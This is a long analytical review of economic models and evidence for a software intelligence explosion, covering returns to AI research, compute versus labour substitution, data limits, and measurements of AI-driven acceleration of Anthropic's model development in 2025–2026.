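To estimate the actual figure roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that it makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold rise.

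The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. It relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think very likely exaggerate the effect, and staff time is only one input to research. But the gains from the latest points could differ greatly from the average over all 16. Gains of 3 per cent a point for the first eight points and 15 per cent for the last eight would also multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

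The threshold could also be wrong. Epoch's Anson Ho has estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. That would put r at about 2 and the threshold at about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs are growing faster than assumed but progress is not, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

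Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the third elasticity without relying on self-reported productivity. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer implies that one more point of capability is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. For this effect to reach 15 per cent, AI labour would have to account for between half and all of the spending. No company publishes this share, but it was presumably far below half until recently. By this measure, the loop could become self-sustaining as AI takes over the research, though perhaps only just, since some of the money will still have to pay for experiments.

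### Growth spurts

AI will probably speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that when this happens, progress can accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, however much that process improves, unless AI also learns to improve the other.

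Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. If code uses half of the chips' capacity, even the best possible code can only run twice as fast. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where checking results takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster. Testing a new architecture, the basic design of a model, takes much more. AlphaEvolve's record fits this expectation. It wrote much faster code for one part of Gemini's training, but this barely shortened the training as a whole. A year of rapid progress on easily tested problems would therefore be weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

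A spurt could also be narrow, because the loop needs only the skills that help with AI research. AI might get much better at optimising algorithms, and at other tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics, while improving slowly at other work. But narrow progress could suddenly become broad if, for example, it led to an algorithm that learns new tasks from very few examples.

### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

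In the model with λ and β, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and divides progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

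Neither kind of progress is enough alone. If AI labour only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more of them, so each task gets less computing power. Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and both have to be above 1:

- **Efficiency return: λη/β.** Here η is the percentage rise in AI labour per chip when the level of technology rises by 1 per cent.
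- **Capability return: λμ/((1−σ)β).** Here μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

In the long run, the lower return determines the pace. Tadepalli takes σ to be 0.61, so tasks can only partly replace each other. At that value, halving the share of human-only tasks raises the ceiling on total research about sixfold, but research gets close to the ceiling only if AI labour is plentiful.

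Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. He estimates the capability return at 3.45, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Capability therefore seems to be improving fast enough, while efficiency is right at the threshold of 1. Because the inputs are uncertain, he also drew 200,000 random combinations from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the combinations, which is a more reliable finding.

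The model doesn't quite describe fully automated research, because it always leaves some tasks to humans. If AI could do every task, the capability condition would no longer apply and acceleration would depend only on the efficiency return. Tadepalli also counts better work on the same task as a gain in efficiency, so AI with better research judgement than any human could raise that return well above 1.07. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it could lower the return.

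The speed of efficiency progress affects these results more than anything else. Simulated explosions occurred in none of the fifth of combinations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it improved fastest. Published estimates of that speed differ widely. One, based on falling prices for the same level of performance, is a 3.2-fold improvement a year, while another is about 9 per cent a year.

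The low estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing power. Only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9 per cent a year, was independent of scale. This is a serious problem for an explosion on fixed chips, because past progress may have relied on a growing supply of chips. Putting the 9 per cent rate into Tadepalli's formula gives an efficiency return of about 0.1.

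Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of improvement. An r of 0.1 is therefore probably too pessimistic, but nobody knows how many such improvements they would find, so the higher estimates may not apply to a fixed stock of chips either.

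### Naam's case for diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far, though he still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

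The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies a much smaller gap, since 9 per cent is more than half of 15. The disagreement is mainly about how much AI helps researchers now. For the loop to fall short by a factor of five to ten, each point of capability would have to raise research productivity by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Over 16 points, that would make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, compared with about four times at 9 per cent per point. The lower range is quite believable, given that technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times and that labour is only part of research.

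As long as humans do the research and improvements get harder to find, steady progress takes exponentially more effort, whether r is 0.5 or 5. Sustaining Moore's law took ever more researchers, despite a return of about five. Naam's point about resources is therefore true, but it does not show that the loop is weak. The loop's strength depends on how much progress each doubling of effort brings, which most of the estimates above put at close to one doubling of software or somewhat more.

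The lack of visible acceleration is also weaker evidence than it seems. Until recently AI did little of the research, so a curve fitted to past progress mostly reflects the work of human researchers with a growing supply of chips. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the measure used. METR's measure of task length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days since 2023, which looks like acceleration, though spending on chips and staff also rose sharply. Mild acceleration is hard to see in a short record. With the growth exponent of 1.05 from Davidson and Houlden's central case, the sixth doubling would take only 16 per cent less time than the first.

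Naam accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he calls for better data. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, finds the argument cogent but remains agnostic because it rests on so many assumptions. The estimates that favour an explosion also rest on many assumptions. Most put r between about 0.8 and 4, and on fixed chips the likely range extends well below 1.

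## Whether experiments would run short of computing power

Most of the estimates in the last section assume that more or better researchers would speed up research even if the number of chips stayed the same. But people who build AI can rarely tell from theory whether an idea will work. To find out whether a new training method helps, they train one model with it and one without, then compare the two. They usually start with small models and repeat the promising tests on larger ones, since an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A million AI researchers could come up with a huge number of ideas but would have no extra chips to test them on.

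Experiments already use most of the compute that AI companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90 per cent to training that did not directly shape a released model. Compute also costs more than staff. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute at 59 to 75 per cent of research spending. The lower figure comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. AI systems doing research would need chips too, so a company with a fixed stock would have to divide it between running those systems and running experiments.

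### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual one keeps the elasticity of substitution, σ, constant. With K for experimental compute, L for research labour and equal weights on both, the amount of research done is:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If K and L are both 1, F is also 1. Suppose L then rises to 10 while K stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, all the exponents are −1, so F = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero and F approaches 2. At σ = 2, the inner exponents are ½ and the outer one is 2, so F = (½ + ½√10)², or about 4.3, and F has no upper limit as labour grows. At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = √(KL), which gives about 3.2.

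| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2 | 32 | 266 |

The value of σ makes little difference when labour doubles but a very large difference when labour grows a thousandfold, as it might if AI did the research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ means for an AI that improves its own software. Their conditions can be applied to the example from the last section that ran away on fixed chips, with λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and a growth exponent of 1.3:

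- **σ above 1:** labour can take over from compute, and the exponent approaches 1.3 as before.
- **σ = 1:** extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With equal weights the exponent is 0.9, so progress gradually slows.
- **σ below 1:** research effort reaches its ceiling, and the exponent falls towards 0.5, the same as for a fixed human staff.

Progress can therefore gradually slow even without a hard ceiling. Ho and Whitfill set compute's weight at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. At σ = 1, this cuts all their estimates of the return to research by two-thirds, to below 1.

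### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If its relative price halves and σ is 0.5, a company that wants the most research for its money will use only 41 per cent more compute per researcher, so the ratio of its compute spending to wages falls. With a σ of 2.58, it will use six times as much compute per researcher, and that ratio triples. When companies spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting cheaper, they are probably using it to replace something else.

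The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. Compute per employee rose so steeply that the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. If the price of a calculation halves while those models grow tenfold, each such experiment costs five times as much. In this model, the companies were spending more and more on experiments even as each one became more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

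Whitfill and Wu acknowledge weaknesses in both estimates. They do not know which model is right, the sample is small, and they had to guess many of the wages and chip prices. The staff figures include people who do no research. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

This last assumption weakens the second model the most. It implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect the model is meant to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model fits the data almost perfectly.

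The first result isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is under the threshold of 1, though too close to it to be sure that the true value is below 1. The companies were also replacing labour with compute, while an intelligence explosion on fixed chips requires replacing compute with labour. Whitfill and Wu assume in their formula that substitution works equally well in both directions.

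The study establishes that the effect of a fixed supply of chips depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. If small experiments are informative enough, the fixed supply may not slow progress much.

### Speed limits and smaller experiments

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote several of the estimates in the last section, argues that they are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the case for a compute bottleneck and his replies to it. Economists' estimates of σ between labour and equipment run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, any σ below 1 implies that unlimited labour could speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

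| σ | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 (roughly American manufacturing) | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |

Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every piece of code. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from extra thought. He concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

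Davidson based that range on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers. Values within it give very different limits, because a small change in σ near 1 moves the limit a long way. He expects these differences to matter little in the early stages of an explosion. But with a thousand times the labour, research is 32 times as fast at σ = 1 and only about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83, so the difference would show up fairly soon.

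His objections to borrowing σ from other industries are more convincing. Most estimates cover short periods in which the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two, a range in which σ has little visible effect. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make better use of plentiful labour, and σ appears to be closer to 1. Fast AI workers might reorganise in weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that a company would progress about six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

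A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued further against a low σ by imagining a company with today's chips but only one researcher, of average ability, who thinks ten times more slowly than other people. Under the same formula, no number of geniuses could make this company more than a few times faster, yet real AI companies are surely far faster than that. Davidson replied that the formula has to start from a point where neither input is already scarce. Real companies pay heavily for both talent and chips, but the lone researcher would have more chips than he could use.

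Davidson was more impressed by the commenter's historical argument. The compute available for experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were low, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Another commenter objected that compute became vastly cheaper, so companies would have bought much more of it per researcher if the two could replace each other even slightly.

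Davidson also replies that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, so research output doubles too, whatever σ is.

More efficient software would not let a company run more experiments if only experiments close to the size of the largest models are useful and those models use all the compute they can get. A test that takes 1 per cent of the company's chips would still take 1 per cent. Davidson answers that researchers can learn to extrapolate from smaller tests. He adds that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it could a decade ago, yet progress has not visibly slowed.

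A commenter pointed out that the number of tests a single company can run need not have fallen. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still set aside half of its training compute for 500 tests, each at a thousandth of the full scale. Davidson thinks the largest runs now take up a bigger share of a company's chips than they did in 2015, but he isn't confident. Nobody in the exchange had figures to settle the point.

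Experiments also take time. If each depends on the result of the last, the number that can be run in a week limits progress even when chips are plentiful. Davidson accepts that this will slow research somewhat. Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### Gains that depended on scale

Small experiments are a good guide only if the idea being tested helps small and large models about equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most valuable ideas of the past decade did not help both equally. In a revised version of the paper, they estimate the total gain in training efficiency at 3,360-fold, about half their earlier figure, but reach the same conclusion.

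The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Most of the innovations tested cut the compute needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over a pre-2017 model, but combining all the changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

The main exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. A modern transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 2023 compute budgets, switching to transformers increased compute efficiency by a factor of 352. A better way of dividing compute between larger models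 and more training data increased it by a further factor of 3.7, and this gain also depended on scale.

If future gains are like these, part of the benefit of each new algorithm would arrive only when someone trained a larger model. The best algorithms would also be harder to find, because they might look unremarkable in a small test. The transformer is mildly reassuring, since it was already ahead in the small comparisons. A small experiment could have picked it out, but could not have shown how much it would matter.

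These results also cast doubt on how researchers measure algorithmic progress. One example is a series of ever larger transformers with a single later improvement that makes each twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same size. Their efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not rise at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A high growth rate in the past may therefore be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve without more compute.

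The factor of 352 comes from a long extrapolation, since the fitted curves start at 10^16 calculations and the 2023 budget is about a million times larger. LSTMs might also have done better with as much tuning as transformers have received. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference between the fitted slopes were a quarter larger or smaller. But the study stops in 2023 and leaves out the training methods behind reasoning models, which have mattered a great deal since then.

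Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is wrong. They give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, and going further requires more chips. Their main reply, as in the last section, is that researchers with a fixed supply of computing power would shift towards algorithms suited to it. University laboratories, which have few chips, already do this to some extent.

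Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that if algorithms would have improved half as fast had training compute stayed constant, the return to research would be half as high, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". But this halving should not be applied in full to Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, because they had already lowered it a lot to account for researchers on fixed chips having no new scale of hardware to exploit.

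### Data as a second limit

Some apparent algorithmic progress may be due to better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that between 2022 and 2024 companies mostly made models and datasets larger and changed model designs little, though new designs and training methods have begun to contribute more since. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model designs and open datasets of 2019 with those of recent years. The early dataset contained about nine billion tokens, or pieces of words, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The recent one draws on the whole internet, with a trained program selecting text that improves models. Better data seemed to matter much more than better designs, although Patel and Han warn against taking this at face value.

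Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most software progress comes from data quality. That would matter for self-improvement because people have supplied nearly all the good data so far. Companies filter human writing, pay experts to demonstrate their work and have AI rebuild software that people wrote. None of these methods can produce examples much better than people's own work.

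Forethought distinguishes three possible shortages. A company may need more data of a kind it already has, better data for skills its models already practise, or data on skills that are missing altogether. The first should not stop an explosion on fixed chips, since more efficient software gets the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment. The other two are more serious:

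- **Quality:** once AI is better than the best human experts, it has to produce its own examples of even better work. It can do this by thinking for longer, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.
- **Coverage:** models know today's methods from millions of articles, discussions and programs. If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, there will be almost nothing to read about it, and today's models learn poorly from a handful of examples. They might then be worse at research with the new method than with the old one.

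Forethought expects both shortages to slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. If successive doublings would have taken 6, 5 and 4 months, and poor data makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take 9, 7.5 and 6 months, so each is still shorter than the last. This holds if the percentage delay stays the same. Forethought gives reasons to think it would, but has no measurements. If good data became harder to produce with each doubling, the doublings could stop getting shorter. Forethought would be surprised if the two shortages more than doubled the length of an explosion.

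Sceptics expect longer delays. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that many research skills, such as judging which ideas are promising or running a huge computing cluster, are mainly unwritten knowledge held by particular people. Recording that knowledge and learning to train AI on it could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, says a shortage of human experts already limits this work.

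The more easily AI can check its own work, the sooner it can do without those experts. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, because the rules always determined who had won. As Salvaggio noted, no such rules show whether AI has chosen the right thing to investigate.

Producing data also takes compute, already about 20 per cent of AI companies' total, according to guesses reported in Transformer. If its stock of chips is fixed, a company that has to produce more of its data has less compute left for experiments, so a shortage of data would worsen the shortage of compute.

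### Measuring σ directly

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then measure how much progress each makes. Company records can't separate the effects of labour and compute because staff, AI labour and chips have all grown together. People disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from compute for the same reason. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and testing how well algorithms found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Only companies with enormous numbers of chips could check the results at full scale.

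Cunningham and colleagues note that such an experiment would be expensive and suggest two cheaper versions. One uses AI agents instead of people, and the other asks research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey could show which input managers find scarcer, but it would estimate σ poorly. With equal weights, doubling the researchers gives 1.33 times the progress at σ = 0.5 and 1.46 times at σ = 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With 100 times the researchers, progress would be about 2 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 30 times as fast at σ = 2. Few companies could hire 100 times as many people for a test, but a company could run 100 times as many AI agents on a small research problem while holding the compute for experiments fixed.

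In July 2026 the research organisation METR published something close to this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR gave AI agents growing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents made the first savings cheaply, but their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while extra spending on people continued to bring better returns. Because the budget paid for both thinking and experiments, the result does not give a value for σ. It suggests that the agents ran out of good ideas before compute, though the curve comes from a single run.

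Whitfill and Wu announced in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. Their September 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues still calls the evidence on σ inconclusive and lists such an experiment among the data that AI companies could provide. Nobody appears to have published such a trial by late 2026.

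## Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, 2025 to 2026

Company records are a poor substitute for such a trial, but they cover the most important case. Anthropic uses its Claude models to write code, run experiments and help train the next Claude. This work can improve the model itself, whereas an agent that edits only its scaffold cannot. In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers examine how much faster the company had become as a result.

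### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed some 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

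The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With released models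 alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a part in late 2025. Such factors have sped up progress before. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

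Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment but used free access to Claude. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

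Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in a public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, but it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The agreement is some reassurance that METR did not misread the data, but both estimates came from Anthropic's records.

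The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### More code than research

Anthropic's public figures mostly measure activity. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in earlier years. Infobae reported in October that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude's share was above 90 per cent in September and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

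Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, which is a more direct measure of the self-improvement loop. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution.

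Anthropic's models did not improve eight times as fast, let alone 45 times. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and someone has to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the new constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

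Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much producing eight times as much code would increase the value of researchers' work. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the value of their work is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. If AI speeds up only the coding, eight times the code raises that value by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

That result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers will spend the time they save on other things, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for the amount of code to rise eightfold. The freed time makes them 2.75 times as productive overall. If code replaces other work well, they will spend most of their time coding, so a speed-up of less than five times is enough to produce the same rise in code, and they become 2.9 times as productive.

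The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value in that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching a long experiment. Kwa's best guess is a factor of about 2.5, and he says some colleagues disagree with his model.

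Even then, research does not speed up 2.5 times, because it also needs experiments. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post by a commentator on AI forecasting, puts the speed-up of engineering at 1.6 times, but the speed-up of AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The second figure is lower because engineering is only one kind of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

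Test results can mislead in the same way. Anthropic regularly asks each new model to make some training code run faster. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This is a large gain in skill at a task that matters to the company. But Anthropic's engineers had presumably already optimised the code for its large training runs, so the possible speedup there would be far less than 52-fold.

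### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) instead starts from the progress and works back to the researchers in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

1. **From overall progress to software.** Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress. Software then has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
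2. **From software to labour.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour gets a boost, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. **From a first burst to a steady pace.** Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so staying at the new speed takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about ten.

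She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including reading, thinking and meetings. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. These reports are weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly worded and hard to answer accurately. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

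Cotra's steps also magnify any error in the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to different estimates of overall progress, assuming that software supplies half of that progress and that labour and compute have equal weights.

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 2 | 4 |
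| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 (high end) | 4.6 | 21 |

The public evidence is therefore compatible with researchers working three or twenty times as fast. The lower figure would fit well with Kwa's estimate from code for the second quarter of 2026.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But a large speed-up does not necessarily sustain itself. With equal weights, researchers who work ten times as fast raise total research effort only about threefold. Spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this increase comes to 7 or 8 per cent a point, about half of what Cunningham and colleagues think the loop needs. The increase per point may well have been above average for the most recent points.

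### How much came from extra experiments

Cotra's second step assumes that compute for experiments did not grow any faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a different use of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became much more productive would have had a strong reason to give them more chips as well. His reply uses this formula:

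software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The weights come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which Ryan Greenblatt used the model. In April, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI had yet made Anthropic's staff work four times as fast, but the figure is a useful example. With the same chips, researchers who work four times as fast speed up software progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. They also have four times as many ideas to test, so an extra chip is now worth more than it costs. The company gains by adding chips until it has four times as many, at which point the value of one more chip has fallen to its original level. The extra chips speed up progress by a further factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9, so the faster researchers and extra chips together make progress four times as fast.

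Labour accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up and compute for 45 per cent, regardless of how large the speed-up is. These are shares of the exponents, because the two contributions multiply. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 per cent and attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute.

This also changes Cotra's result. To make software progress three times as fast, AI would have to make researchers 7.4 times as fast if research compute had stayed on its old growth path, but only three times as fast if compute had risen along with their speed. The speed-up needed today would be higher in both cases because easy ideas would still run out faster.

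The argument assumes that Anthropic could get more chips at the same price, but it has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and from paying customers. If the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute, the company would add far fewer, and AI would again account for 80 per cent of the combined effect. That is a steep rise, but nobody outside the company knows the real figure. There is some evidence that researchers want more compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one at Anthropic who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

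Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do, and has no record of what Anthropic did. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. The company has since included compute allocation among the measures it publishes. One snapshot can't show growth, though, and the comparison needs figures from before October 2025.

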